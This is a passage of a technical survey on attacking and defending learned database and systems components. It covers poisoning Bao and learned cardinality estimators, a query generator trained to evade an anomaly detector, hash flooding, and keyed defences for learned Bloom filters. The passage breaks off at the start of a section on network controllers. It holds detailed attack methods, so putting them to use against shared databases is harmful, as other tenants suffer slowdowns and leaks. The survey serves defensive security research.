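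Retraining Bao every 1,000 queries instead of every 100 would keep a poisoned model in use for longer and make Bao slower to adapt when tables or workloads change. The saving in training time does little to justify these drawbacks, since Marcus and colleagues needed only about three minutes to train on 5,000 results. Less frequent retraining takes little effort but gives weak protection, and it makes most sense alongside private training.

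### Tracking which data influenced which decision

Information-flow tracking labels each stored result with the tenant it came from. A model inherits the labels of all the data it trained on, and every plan it chooses inherits the model's labels. The database can then block the use of a model for any tenant who is not allowed to learn about data with one of those labels.

With a single shared network, every decision carries every tenant's label, so the rule would forbid nearly every decision. Enforcing it among tenants who do not trust each other would again require separate models. Tracking is more useful when information may flow in one direction. Suppose 60 of every 100 queries come from the public, 30 from staff and 10 from administrators. The public model trains on the public queries, the staff model on the public and staff queries, and the administrators' model on all 100. The staff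 model then gets three times as much data as it would with complete separation, and the administrators' model ten times as much.

This arrangement stops the public from learning about administrators' queries through the models, but it lets the public poison the administrators' model. Blocking both attacks requires a quota on public training data or a return to full separation. The labels take little space to store and also let an operator delete one tenant's results and retrain after an attack.

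### Leaks through shared memory and hardware

Even with separate models, tenants still share the database's buffer pool, the area of memory that holds recently read parts of tables. If the victim has just run a query, much of the data it read may still be there, which would make the same query run faster for the attacker. The same leak exists with PostgreSQL's ordinary optimiser, so it should not count against machine learning.

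Bao can worsen leakage between tenants who share a buffer pool. If the operator includes the pool's contents in the network's inputs, other tenants' recent reads can change the plan Bao chooses, even when each tenant has a separate model. Private training does not prevent this leak, because the information enters when the model makes a prediction. Removing those inputs does prevent it, but Bao can then no longer favour plans that use data already in memory.

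*Heuristic Search Space Partitioning for Low-Latency Multi-Tenant Cloud Queries* (2026) treats interference between tenants in shared buffer pools as a performance problem and reduces it by making each query read less data. Reading less data might also shrink the traces a query leaves, but would not remove them. Separate buffer pools would remove them, but they would also divide the memory and store some data twice.

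A query's traces usually last longer in Bao than in the buffer pool. Marcus and colleagues note that analytical queries often read so much data that one query's effect on the cache is short-lived, whereas its result stays in Bao's training data until 2,000 newer ones replace it. A shared model could therefore expose queries that someone ran hours earlier, while a shared pool mostly exposes very recent ones.

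Tenants on the same machine also share its processor caches, memory bandwidth and disks. Heavy use by one tenant slows the others' queries, and those slower times enter their training data. One tenant can therefore still distort another's separate model by overloading the machine. Preventing this requires reserved capacity or separate machines, because flushing or partitioning hardware state addresses only the traces left in the processor.

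## Learned cardinality estimators: screening queries and bounding estimates

Bao chooses among plans that an existing optimiser produces. Another approach keeps the optimiser's method of comparing plans and uses learning to improve the row-count estimates it relies on. Cardinality estimation means predicting how many rows a step of a query will return, without running it. A conventional database does this with histograms and small samples of each table, while a learned cardinality estimator uses a trained model.

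### How a wrong estimate leads to a slow plan

The usual measure of accuracy is the q-error. If a step really returns y rows and the estimate is ŷ, then

$$\text{q-error} = \max\left(\frac{\hat{y}}{y}, \frac{y}{\hat{y}}\right)$$

A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1. If a step returns 1,000 rows, estimates of 10 and 100,000 both have a q-error of 100.

Underestimates usually do more harm than overestimates. Suppose a loop join takes 1 millisecond per row, while a hash join takes 1 second to set up and then 0.01 milliseconds per row. The loop join is faster for up to about 1,000 rows.

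| True rows | Estimated rows | q-error | Join chosen | Time taken | Best possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | Loop | 1,000 s | 11 s |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | Hash | 11 s | 11 s |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Hash | 1 s | 0.1 s |

The low estimate in the first row wastes more than 16 minutes. The high estimate in the last row has the same q-error but wastes less than a second. The error in the middle row does no harm, because it doesn't change the choice of join.

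Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators*, describe a query from a benchmark built on the IMDB film database. With an accurate estimate of about 9.5 billion rows for the final join, the optimiser used hash joins and the query took 68 minutes. After an attack on the estimator, the estimate was one row, so the optimiser switched to loop joins and the query took almost 27 hours.

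### Learning from queries or from data

A query-trained estimator learns from past queries paired with the number of rows each returned. *PACE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Microsoft's SCOPE, Amazon Redshift and GaussDB among the commercial systems that have deployed such estimators. A data-trained estimator learns from the tables, without using queries for training. It models how values are distributed, including which values tend to occur together, and estimates row counts from that distribution. Hybrid estimators learn from both queries and data.

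The type of estimator determines who can poison it. Anyone who can run queries, even with read-only access, can supply training examples to a query-trained estimator, whereas poisoning a data-trained estimator requires permission to change rows.

### PACE: poisoning with queries that look normal

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study can only read from the database. One of their examples is an employee with a grievance, and another is a cloud company that rents a competitor's database in order to make it perform badly. The attacker knows the names of the tables and columns but does not know the model or its training data. Two ordinary commands fill much of the gap: EXPLAIN shows the model's estimate for a query, and COUNT gives the true number of rows. The attack then has four steps:

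1. The attacker trains six types of estimator, compares their accuracy and speed with the database's, and keeps the most similar type. This guess was right 87.5% of the time, and a wrong guess reduced the damage by only 8.2% on average.
2. The attacker trains a copy of the database's model, using both its estimates and the true counts.
3. A neural network called the generator learns to produce harmful queries. In each round, the copy trains on the generated queries, and the generator adjusts to increase the copy's error on a set of target queries. An anomaly detector penalises queries that look unlike past ones.
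4. The attacker runs the finished queries and waits for the database to update its model.

The attack used 450 queries against models trained on 10,000 queries. The mean q-error rose 26-fold on a single table of vehicle registrations and 370-fold on IMDB. Across three multi-table datasets, a set of 20 test queries took between 2 and 12 times as long as before the attack. Randomly generated queries slowed the same test queries by at most 7%.

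The experiment favours the attacker because the attacker knows the target queries and the model updates itself on the hostile queries alone. In a busy shared database, the update would also include honest queries, which would probably dilute the poison. But Zhang and colleagues raised the q-error of one IMDB estimator 131-fold with only 225 queries, so a quota for each tenant would have to be very strict.

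Learned index advisors, which recommend indexes for a database to build, are open to a similar attack. Li and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who poisoned such advisors. A poisoned advisor could recommend unneeded indexes, each of which would take up storage and slow insertions for every tenant.

### Altering a small share of the data

Li and colleagues designed an attack that works on all three types of estimator. They alter one table, train the estimator on the altered database, and test it on the original. A tenant could create this mismatch between training and test data by deleting rows before training and restoring them afterwards, or by withholding new rows until training ends. Ordinary updates also create it by accident.

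The attacker does not need to know which model the database uses. A good estimator closely reproduces the true counts in its training data, so the attacker can plan from those counts. Suppose a query returns 2,034 rows, of which 2,025 involve one film and 9 involve another. If the attacker removes the first film's single row from the table of films before training, an accurate model learns to predict 9 rows. When that row is restored, the q-error is 226.

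Finding the most damaging set of changes for many queries at once is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Li and colleagues choose one change at a time and prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best possible attack. On IMDB, they made 500,000 changes to the table of film titles, which is 0.8% of the rows in the database but 20% of the rows in that table.

| Estimator | Learns from | 90th-percentile q-error, no attack | After random changes | After the attack | Run time, no attack (hours) | Run time after the attack (hours) |
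|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWNN | Queries | 65 | 65 | 32,900 | 2.7 | 48.6 |
| MSCN | Queries | 14 | 20 | 6,200 | 2.3 | 35.7 |
| NeuroCard | Data | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2,970 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| FactorJoin | Data | 6.8 | 5.5 | 156,000 | 2.2 | 34.3 |
| ALECE | Both | 2.6 | 2.7 | 9,320 | 1.7 | 34.2 |
| RobustMSCN | Both | 4.4 | 5.4 | 815 | 2.1 | 13.0 |

Random changes barely affected accuracy, so an estimator that copes well with ordinary drift may still fail under attack. RobustMSCN held up comparatively well, probably in part because it received up-to-date statistics about the original data during the test.

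Smaller attacks did much less damage to overall run time. On a second dataset, from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, Li and colleagues tested an estimator that reproduced the altered data's counts exactly. The workload took about 31,000 seconds when they changed 2.5% of the attacked table, 52,000 at 5% and 143,000 at 10%. Without an attack, the six learned estimators took between 21,000 and 32,000 seconds. Retraining whenever 2% or 3% of a table has changed might therefore prevent most of the slowdown. However, changing a few rows can still ruin an individual query, and an attacker could change rows repeatedly to force constant retraining.

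### Screening the training queries

A database could screen each query before training its cardinality estimator on it, but only by checking whether the query looks unusual. It could not detect poisoning queries by looking for false labels, because the database itself supplies the true row count for each one.

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack trained to evade such a screen. Their detector is a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct past queries, and it flags any query it reconstructs badly. Training the generator of poisoning queries to evade it made those queries 72% less abnormal, by their measure, but reduced the damage by only 7.6%.

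This result comes from one dataset and the attacker's own detector, so a defender's detector might catch more. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a detector on the queries that PACE generates, but leave this to future work. An attacker could then train a new generator against a copy of that detector. Keeping the query history private may be more useful, because the attacker needs a sample of past queries to learn what looks normal, and a tenant who sees only their own queries would have to guess.

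Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much overhead screening adds to the database. Running a small network once per query should take little time compared with an analytical query that runs for seconds. False alarms also matter less than they do for an index, since the database can still answer a flagged query and leave it out of the training data. But when a customer launches a new application, its queries will look unusual, and the estimator will stay inaccurate on them as long as the screen keeps rejecting them.

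### Choosing or combining estimators

Very simple models are harder to poison. On IMDB, the PACE attack raised the 95th-percentile q-error of a linear model from 249 to 495, and that of MSCN, a neural network, from 31 to about 60,000. Zhang and colleagues, who tested the linear model as part of the attack experiment, attribute its resistance to its small number of parameters. A linear model also runs faster than a neural network, but having so few parameters makes its estimates for ordinary queries less accurate. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much this slows those queries.

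Poisoned queries cannot affect data-trained estimators, because these estimators do not train on queries. When Li and colleagues ran PACE against NeuroCard and FactorJoin, the q-errors did not change, but their own attack worked on both.

Li and colleagues also tested an ensemble, in which a small additional network computes a weighted sum of all six models' estimates. After their attack, the ensemble was about as accurate as the best individual estimator. This makes sense because the attack pushes all six models towards the same wrong counts, and averaging helps most when models make different mistakes. With the ensemble, though, the operator doesn't need to know in advance which estimator will be most accurate under attack.

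They did not test the ensemble against an attack adapted to it or report its overhead. The Stack Exchange workload has 146 queries with 2,603 subqueries, or about 18 per query. If the optimiser needs an estimate for each subquery, planning an average query with a six-model ensemble takes over 100 model runs.

### Adding noise to the estimates

The other countermeasure from Li and colleagues adds a random amount to every estimate:

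$$\text{new estimate} = \text{estimate} + |\alpha \eta|$$

Here η is normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation as the estimator's outputs, and α sets its strength. The added amount is never negative, so it raises the very low estimates that cause the worst plans. Li and colleagues compare the idea to differential privacy, but this simpler effect may account for much of the benefit.

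Suppose the standard deviation is one million rows and α is 0.001, which adds about 800 rows to an estimate on average. If a query returns a million rows and the poisoned estimate is 1, the q-error falls from a million to about 1,250. If another query returns 10 rows and the estimate is correct, its q-error rises from 1 to 81.

In tests on two of the estimators, suitable noise reduced the mean q-error after the attack by up to a factor of 1,000. The best value of α varied with the dataset and the estimator, and values above 1 did more harm than the attack. Generating the noise takes almost no time, so the main drawback is lost accuracy. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the noise. Such an attacker could add rows before training to make the estimates too high, and the noise would then make them slightly worse, though high estimates usually waste less time than low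 ones.

### Testing an update before using it

An operator could keep a set of trusted queries with known row counts and reject any new model that performs badly on them. Neither of the two attack studies tests this defense. PACE raised the 90th-percentile q-error of one IMDB estimator from 22 to about 4,600, so even a loose limit on q-error would have caught the attack. An attacker who knew the trusted queries could train the generator to preserve the model's accuracy on them, as Zhang and colleagues trained it to produce queries that pass the anomaly detector. The operator should therefore keep the trusted queries secret and change them from time to time.

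This check would miss the attack by Li and colleagues if it ran only before the update. At that point the model is accurate, because the trusted queries return the same altered counts that it learned. The error appears only when the missing rows arrive, so the database has to keep testing the model while it is in use.

Continuous testing requires up-to-date row counts, which take work to maintain. In *SWatcher+*, Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026) measured a basic monitor that tracked the true counts of up to 1,500 single-table subqueries. In one test with frequent data updates, monitoring and retraining took 116 seconds and saved only 66 seconds of query time. About 63% of the overhead came from processing the updates.

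The basic monitor dealt with ordinary drift, but two of its rules would need to change before it faced an attacker. It retrains the model when the 90th-percentile q-error gets too high, so an attack that ruins the estimates for fewer than 10% of the sampled queries might not trigger retraining. It also raises its error limit by half whenever the retrained model still exceeds that limit, so an attacker who made ten retrainings in a row fail could raise the limit 58-fold.

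### Correcting estimates when the data drifts

When a monitor detects drift, the database can switch to its conventional estimator until it has retrained the model. Queries lose the benefit of the learned estimator during that time, and an attacker who can trigger the switch can prolong the loss.

SWatcher+, the full system built by Liu and colleagues, keeps the learned estimator and corrects individual estimates. It tracks exact counts only for single-table conditions where an error would change the plan. For joins, it stores correction factors based on queries that have already run. When too many estimates need correcting, it retrains the model.

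With MSCN as the estimator, running times with SWatcher+ were between 44% and 101% of those with periodic retraining, even though Liu and colleagues chose the best retraining interval after seeing the results. SWatcher+ was faster for 14 of the 16 query types. The comparison included changing data and workloads but no attacker.

The corrections for joins could come too late in a deliberate attack, because the database gets a join's true row count by running it, which would take almost 27 hours in the IMDB example. A check during execution could limit the delay by stopping a join once it has returned far more rows than predicted and choosing a new plan. This would waste the work already done, so the threshold for stopping should be high enough that ordinary errors rarely reach it.

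### Guaranteed bounds on the number of rows

A database can also calculate a limit that the true row count cannot exceed. If table R has |R| rows, and no value in the join column of table S occurs more than d times, then

$$|R \bowtie S| \le |R| \times d$$

where the left-hand side is the number of rows in the join. For example, if a shop has 1,000 customers in Geneva and no customer has placed more than 50 orders, joining those customers with their orders returns at most 50,000 rows. *Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation* (2024) describes the main advantage of such bounds as a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the data, which neither traditional nor learned estimators can offer.

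The simplest way to use the bound is to clamp estimates, lowering any that exceed the bound to match it. This limits overestimates but does not correct underestimates, which are more harmful. In the IMDB example, the poisoned estimate of one row was far below any valid upper bound, so clamping would not have changed the 27-hour plan.

To protect against low estimates, the optimiser has to plan for the bound itself, at least when deciding whether to use a join that becomes very slow with many rows. With the join times in the earlier example, a bound of 50,000 rows leads to a hash join. If the step returns only 100 rows, the query takes 1 second instead of 0.1. This slows honest users' small queries every time, whether or not anyone attacks.

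An attacker can also try to loosen the bound. If one account in Geneva places 100,000 orders, d rises from 50 to 100,000 and the bound for the 1,000 customers rises to 100 million. A better method uses every customer's order count, not just the maximum. The bound is then 100,000 plus 999 times 50, or about 150,000.

Several estimators, including the recent LpBound (2025), use a compressed form of this fuller information. *Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation* reports that two such estimators give much better bounds than an earlier one based on maximum frequencies, while using less memory and keeping estimation time short. Different bounds are also easy to combine, since the smallest of several valid bounds is still valid.

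The guarantee is proven, so it covers hostile data as well as ordinary drift, but only if the statistics are current. A bound calculated while an attacker is holding back rows can be too low once those rows arrive. The database therefore has to update its counts with every insertion, which adds some work to each write. Updates for deletions are less urgent, because a bound that was valid before a deletion remains valid afterwards.

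## Learned Bloom filters: randomisation with a secret key

The best-developed defence for learned Bloom filters depends on keeping a short random key secret, unlike a guaranteed bound on row counts, which holds even if the attacker knows everything about the database.

A Bloom filter is a compact summary of a set. Software uses it to check whether a key might be in the set before starting a slower search. The filter never rejects a key that is in the set, but it occasionally accepts one that isn't, which is called a false positive. Attackers try to find false positives or create more of them.

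### Eight bits and two hash functions

A Bloom filter starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To add a key, the software applies several hash functions to it. Each function turns the key into a position in the row, and the software sets the bit at that position to 1. To look up a key, the software computes the positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the key has not been added.

This example uses a filter of 8 bits, numbered 0 to 7, and keys below 64. Both hash functions divide the key by 8, and one returns the remainder while the other returns the whole-number quotient.

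| Key | Remainder | Quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, added | 1 | 2 | Sets bits 1 and 2 |
| 42, added | 2 | 5 | Sets bits 2 and 5 |
| 30, looked up | 6 | 3 | Both bits are 0, so "no" |
| 13, looked up | 5 | 1 | Both bits are 1, so "yes", a false positive |

With n keys, m bits and k well-mixed hash functions, the false-positive rate is approximately

$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

Ten bits per key and seven hash functions give a rate of about 0.8%.

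A learned Bloom filter, also proposed in Kraska and colleagues' 2017 paper, puts a model in front of a small backup Bloom filter. The model estimates how likely a key is to be in the set. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the answer is "yes". Otherwise the software checks the backup filter, which contains the members the model misses.

Suppose the set has 1,000 members, and the model recognises 900 of them but wrongly accepts 1% of non-members. The backup filter has to hold only the other 100, so it needs 1,000 bits instead of 10,000. The overall false-positive rate is about 1.8%, with 1% from the model and 0.8% from the backup filter. The design saves memory if the model takes up less than 9,000 bits. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) reports that the gaming company Roblox cut the cost of some production database queries by 25% with learned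 filters.

### What a false positive costs

LevelDB and RocksDB, two widely used storage engines, keep records on disk in several sorted batches, with a Bloom filter in memory for each. Without the filters, an engine would have to search every batch to establish that a key doesn't exist. The filters normally rule out nearly all the batches, but each false positive causes an unnecessary disk read. In *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments*, Tirmazi (2025) stored 10 million keys in each engine and looked up 50,000 missing ones. As the filters' false-positive rate rose, these lookups took up to twice as long in LevelDB and up to eight times as long in RocksDB.

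An attacker who can insert records can raise the false-positive rate by choosing keys that each set k new bits. Only m/k such keys fill the filter with ones, after which every lookup returns "yes". A filter of 4,096 bits with seven hash functions takes 585 of these keys to fill, compared with nearly 5,000 random ones. Suitable keys are easy to find when the hash functions are public. Tirmazi's simple search program needed about 11 seconds to fill a LevelDB filter of that size. Sizing the filter to the number of keys limits the damage. With ten bits and seven hash functions per key, an attacker's keys can set at most 70% of the bits, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.8% to about 8%.

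An attacker who can only query the filter can still search for existing false positives. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, give the example of a web cache that checks a filter before searching its disk. An attacker can learn the filter's answers by timing the responses, and eventually send requests that nearly all cause useless disk searches. In a spam filter that stores approved senders in a Bloom filter, a false positive lets spam through.

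### The precedent of hash flooding

Hash tables had a similar problem. A hash table stores each record in a slot calculated from its key. In an attack known as hash flooding, an attacker sends many keys that lead to the same slot, so each insertion has to step past all the earlier ones. Inserting 100,000 such keys takes about 5 billion steps.

The standard defence is to mix a secret random value into the hash function, so that outsiders can't work out which keys collide. Aumasson and Bernstein (*SipHash*, 2012) proposed that hash tables switch to their keyed function, SipHash, which uses a 128-bit key and processes a 16-byte input in 140 processor cycles. In the Linux kernel's documentation, Donenfeld (*SipHash*) recommends the function as a replacement for some uses of older hash functions.

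The attack has not disappeared. *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) describes a flaw that the server software Node.js fixed in March 2026. Its JavaScript engine, V8, hashed ordinary text with a secret value but hashed text that looked like a whole number without one. A message of about 2 megabytes could make a powerful laptop hang for half a minute. A secret protects against the attack only if it affects which keys collide. An earlier version of Node.js let attackers generate collisions without knowing the secret, according to *CVE-2025-27209 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

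Keying also works for Bloom filters, since they do not store keys in order.

### Naor and Yogev's result

Naor and Yogev define security against an adaptive attacker as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a set of n keys, and the system builds a filter for it.
2. The attacker looks up t other keys one at a time, and sees each answer before choosing the next key.
3. The attacker names a new key that is neither in the set nor among those already looked up.

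The attacker wins if the new key is a false positive. The filter is secure if no efficient attacker can win with probability noticeably above ε, the filter's normal false-positive rate.

Storing the whole set exactly would prevent false positives but use the memory that the filter is meant to save. Naor and Yogev therefore considered only non-trivial filters, which use less memory than an exact list. They proved that secure non-trivial filters exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and modern cryptography rests on the assumption that such functions exist.

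One direction of the proof shows how to build a secure filter. One-way functions make it possible to construct a pseudorandom permutation, which uses a secret key to scramble inputs in a way that no efficient attacker can distinguish from a random permutation. Cryptographers believe the encryption standard AES behaves this way. The system scrambles every item before adding it to the filter or looking it up. A carefully chosen item is then no more likely to be a false positive than a random one. The only extra memory is for the secret key, typically 16 bytes.

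The other direction relies on an attack in which the attacker looks up many random keys and records the answers. If one-way functions did not exist, the attacker could efficiently work backwards to a set and random choices that would have produced those answers. These would define a copy of the filter accurate enough for the attacker to search for false positives offline. The result also covers filters that randomise their answers or change their contents after each lookup, so neither technique can replace cryptography.

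Naor and Yogev's filter took 45 to 49 nanoseconds per operation with hardware support for AES, compared with 30 to 34 for the fastest unkeyed hash function they tested. That is about 45% longer, but the extra 15 nanoseconds are negligible next to a disk read.

Tirmazi's version for storage engines added more overhead. Lookups of existing keys became 30% slower in LevelDB and 6% slower in RocksDB, and insertions became 39% and 49% slower, respectively. Under attack, lookups of missing keys took 60% less time in LevelDB and 78% less in RocksDB than in the unprotected engines. Tirmazi scrambled the stored keys themselves, which separates neighbouring keys and so would make range queries impractical. Scrambling only the filter's inputs would avoid this.

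### Why the key cannot go in front of the model

Scrambling a learned filter's inputs before they reach the model, as a defence against attack, would leave the model with nothing to learn from. A model that recognises malicious web addresses relies on features such as their length, the number of digits, or whether they contain an IP address. Scrambling would turn every address into a random-looking string, so the model could at best memorise the training examples, which would use up the memory it was meant to save.

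V8's developers faced a related problem because the engine saves time by recovering numbers from their hashes. They chose a keyed scrambling that V8 can quickly undo. Undoing the scrambling just before the model runs would not help a learned filter, because the model would then respond to the attacker's input exactly as it would without a key.

Protecting only the backup filter does not work either, because keys that the model accepts never reach it. Almashaqbeh and colleagues describe two attacks by Reviriego and colleagues (2021) that exploit this gap. In one, the attacker tries keys until one gets a "yes", then changes a few bits at a time to produce similar keys the model also accepts. In the other, the attacker can inspect the model and edits a harmless web address until it looks malicious to the model, for example by removing the "s" from "https". Reviriego and colleagues suggested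 adding a second backup filter or switching to a classical filter after detecting an attack, but tested neither.

### Four security games

Almashaqbeh and colleagues extend Naor and Yogev's game to learned filters. In every version of the game, the attacker chooses the set the filter stores but never sees the secret keys.

| Game | Lookups the attacker chooses | What the attacker can observe | Construction proved secure |
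|---|---|---|---|
| Always-bet | All | Answers only | PRP-LBF and Cuckoo-LBF |
| Fully adaptive | All | Answers, the trained model and the filters' contents | PRP-LBF |
| Partially adaptive | A fraction α, with the rest random | As above, including answers to the random lookups | PRP-LBF |
| Bet-or-pass | All | As in the fully adaptive game | Cuckoo-LBF |

The partially adaptive game represents a shared database, where one tenant may be hostile while others send ordinary queries.

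In the bet-or-pass game, the attacker either names a key it guesses is a false positive or passes. If ε is the filter's false-positive rate, a correct guess earns 1/ε points, a wrong one loses 1/(1 − ε), and passing scores zero. With ε = 1%, a correct guess earns 100 points and a wrong one loses about 1.01. A random guess is right 1% of the time, so random guessing averages zero. The filter is secure if no efficient attacker can expect to score noticeably above zero.

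This test is stricter because the attacker can wait for favourable conditions. Suppose a filter has a 1% chance of being built so badly that it always returns "yes", and otherwise works perfectly. Its average false-positive rate is 1%, but an attacker who recognises a bad filter can bet only then and win every time. Ordinary Bloom filters have a milder form of this problem, since some happen to have more bits set than others. Tirmazi (2025) proved in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* that, in all practical cases, a standard Bloom filter fails the bet-or-pass test even when a keyed pseudorandom function protects it.

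### PRP-LBF and Cuckoo-LBF

Both constructions let the model see the original input but never let it answer "yes" by itself. The model only decides which of two filters to check. PRP-LBF, named after the pseudorandom permutation, works as follows:

1. The trained model scores every member of the set. Members at or above the threshold go into filter A and the rest into filter B.
2. Each filter has its own secret key, and the system scrambles each member with that key before adding it.
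3. To look up a key, the system runs the model on the original input, chooses A or B from the score, scrambles the input with that filter's secret key, and returns the filter's answer.

Fooling the model now only sends the query to filter A, where a false positive is still a matter of chance. By the theorem, an efficient attacker's chance of naming a new false positive exceeds ε by at most a negligible amount, however many lookups they make. An attacker who can choose between the filters will target the weaker one, so ε must be the higher of their two false-positive rates.

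Cuckoo-LBF makes the same division but replaces the Bloom filters with cuckoo filters. Each cuckoo filter has two tables, and each member has one possible cell in each. The filter stores a short fingerprint of the member, computed with the secret key, in one of these two cells. A lookup computes the input's fingerprints and compares them with the contents of the input's two cells. With 8-bit fingerprints, a non-member matches by chance at most about 2 times in 256, or 0.8%.

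Cuckoo filters can run out of suitable cells. In their experiments, Almashaqbeh and colleagues left out any member that had no place after 5,000 attempts to rearrange the table. A lookup for such a member could return "no", and a database that relied on this answer would fail to find an existing record. A production system would have to rebuild the filter instead of leaving the member out.

### What the protection costs

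If an ordinary learned filter uses m bits, of which m_C are for its backup filter, Almashaqbeh and colleagues give the size of PRP-LBF as

$$m' = m + m_C + 2\lambda$$

where λ is the length of a secret key, usually 128 bits. The two keys take only 32 bytes, so nearly all the extra memory is for the second filter.

This formula makes the second filter the same size as the first, which can leave it badly overfilled. In the earlier example, the original backup filter has 1,000 bits for 100 members. A second filter of 1,000 bits would have to hold the 900 members the model recognises, and its false-positive rate would be about 59%. This would hardly affect honest users, because only 1% of non-members go to that filter, and their overall false-positive rate would fall from 1.8% to 1.4%. But an attacker could deliberately send non-member keys to that filter and get false positives about 59% of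 the time.

Limiting the false-positive rate to 0.8% for every hostile lookup would take ten bits for each of the 1,000 members, whichever filter they are in. The filters alone would then use as much memory as a single classical filter, and the model would add more. A learned filter therefore saves memory only if the operator accepts a higher false-positive rate for attackers than for honest users.

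Almashaqbeh and colleagues compared PRP-LBF with Naor and Yogev's keyed filter by calculation, giving each 2 megabytes for 1.7 million web addresses. PRP-LBF used 1 megabyte for its model and half a megabyte for each of its two filters. They report that PRP-LBF had a lower false-positive rate than the keyed filter as long as less than half of the queries were hostile.

The stated sizes and formula suggest a much lower limit. The classical filter has about 9.4 bits per key and a false-positive rate of about 1%. If the members divide evenly between PRP-LBF's two filters, each filter has 4.7 bits per key and a false-positive rate of about 10%. When one query in ten is hostile, those queries alone produce as many false positives as the classical filter would in total. An uneven division does not help if the attacker targets both filters equally, as the calculation assumes.

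The same researchers also tested both constructions on about 223,000 malicious and 428,000 harmless web addresses. At nearly every memory size, the learned versions had fewer false positives than the corresponding keyed classical filters, though the advantage disappeared when memory was plentiful. The tests included no adversarial queries.

The experiments measured memory and false positives but not lookup time. Each lookup runs the model, as in an ordinary learned filter, and adds at least one keyed computation. When the model classifies the item as being in the set, the lookup also includes a filter check that an ordinary learned filter would skip.

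### What remains exposed

Poisoning the model's training data does not break the theorem, because the security comes from the two filters, which do not use that data. But it can make the model useless or overload one filter. In the example with 1.7 million addresses, a poisoned model that sent every member to the same half-megabyte filter would raise that filter's false-positive rate from about 10% to 32%. The operator should size the filters after training and check how the model has divided the members. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* does not test this attack. For ordinary learned filters, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Learned Bloom Filters for Malicious URL Detection* (2025) shows on real web addresses that poisoned training data causes misidentifications, and proposes a more resistant design.

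The theorem applies to sets that don't change after the filter is built. Almashaqbeh and colleagues leave insertions to future work, although Naor and Yogev's keyed classical filter already supports them. A key prevents an attacker from choosing insertions that set as many new bits as possible, but a filter of fixed size can still fill up.

The games count only new false positives, so they don't cover an attacker who reuses old ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 100,000 random lookups reveal about 1,000 false positives, which the attacker can send repeatedly. In Naor and Yogev's web cache, each false positive works only once because the cache then stores the page. A database has no record to store for a missing key, so it would need to remember recent false positives or keep recently read disk blocks in memory.

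Response times can still show whether the filter returned "yes". This does not help the attacker find new false positives, because the attacker already sees every answer in the games. But it can reveal that another tenant's record probably exists, which the secret key does not hide. Timing can also expose the key. Aumasson and Bernstein warn that AES software often reads memory locations that depend on secret data, which leaves traces in the processor's cache. They designed SipHash to avoid such reads, and hardware AES instructions also avoid them.

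A 128-bit key is impractical to guess, but an attacker who steals it removes the protection completely and can calculate offline which lookup keys will be false positives. If the attacker also obtains the filters' contents, they can test whether any particular record is probably in the set. None of the proofs covers a stolen key.

Replacing the secret key regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. V8 can choose a new secret whenever it restarts because it rebuilds its hash tables then anyway. A filter saved on disk still depends on the old key, so the operator has to rebuild it from the original members. If the storage engine has also scrambled the stored keys, it has to rewrite the data too.

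### Secret keys compared with noise

An attacker can average out a random delay by repeating the same measurement, but repeating a lookup in a keyed filter always gives the same answer, so it reveals nothing more. Looking up a different item reveals something new only about that item. The protection therefore doesn't weaken noticeably as an efficient attacker makes more lookups, whereas the privacy losses from noisy answers add up.

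This depends on the attacker having limited computing power. Naor and Yogev also built a filter that withstands attackers with unlimited computing power, but only for a fixed number of lookups, t, and it needs extra memory proportional to t.

A filter with a secret key still reveals whether an element is probably in the set, since that is its purpose. Hiding an individual member requires adding noise to the filter's contents, as in the differentially private filters that Tirmazi proposes in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*.

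## Learned network controllers: adversarial training, certificates and override rules

A program that decides how fast to send data has to react to what its measurements of delay and packet loss mean, and anyone who shares the network link can change those measurements by sending traffic. Scrambling the inputs with a secret key therefore cannot protect the program. Defences instead train the model to react better or correct it when it reacts badly.

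### From measurements to a sending rate

A sender on a shared link does not know how much capacity is free, so it uses congestion control to find out without overloading the link. The sender's congestion window limits how much data it can have sent that the receiver has not yet acknowledged.

Suppose a link carries 100 megabits per second, and a packet and its acknowledgement take 20 milliseconds in total when nothing is queued. The link is exactly full with 250 kilobytes in transit, or about 167 packets of 1,500 bytes. A window of 100 packets uses only 60% of the capacity. A window of 250 packets leaves 83 packets queued, which delays all traffic on the link by about 10 milliseconds. If the queue overflows, the router drops packets.

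A good controller keeps utilisation (the share of available capacity it uses) high and queueing delay low. Among conventional controllers, TCP Cubic mainly reacts to lost packets, while TCP Vegas slows down when delay rises. BBR estimates the link's capacity and minimum round-trip time to work out how much data the link can hold, as in the example.

A learned controller uses a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, describe how one of them, Orca, combines a network with TCP Cubic:

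1. Cubic adjusts the window continuously as acknowledgements arrive.
2. At regular intervals, the neural network reads recent averages, including throughput, loss rate and queueing delay.
3. The network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and Orca sets the window to

$$W = 2^{2a} \times W_{\text{Cubic}}$$

The network can cut Cubic's window to a quarter or make it four times as large. During training, the reward rises with throughput and falls with loss and delay.

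Sage, another learned controller, was trained on recordings of many conventional controllers. It uses 69 measurements to scale its sending rate every 10 milliseconds.

### Who can change what the model sees

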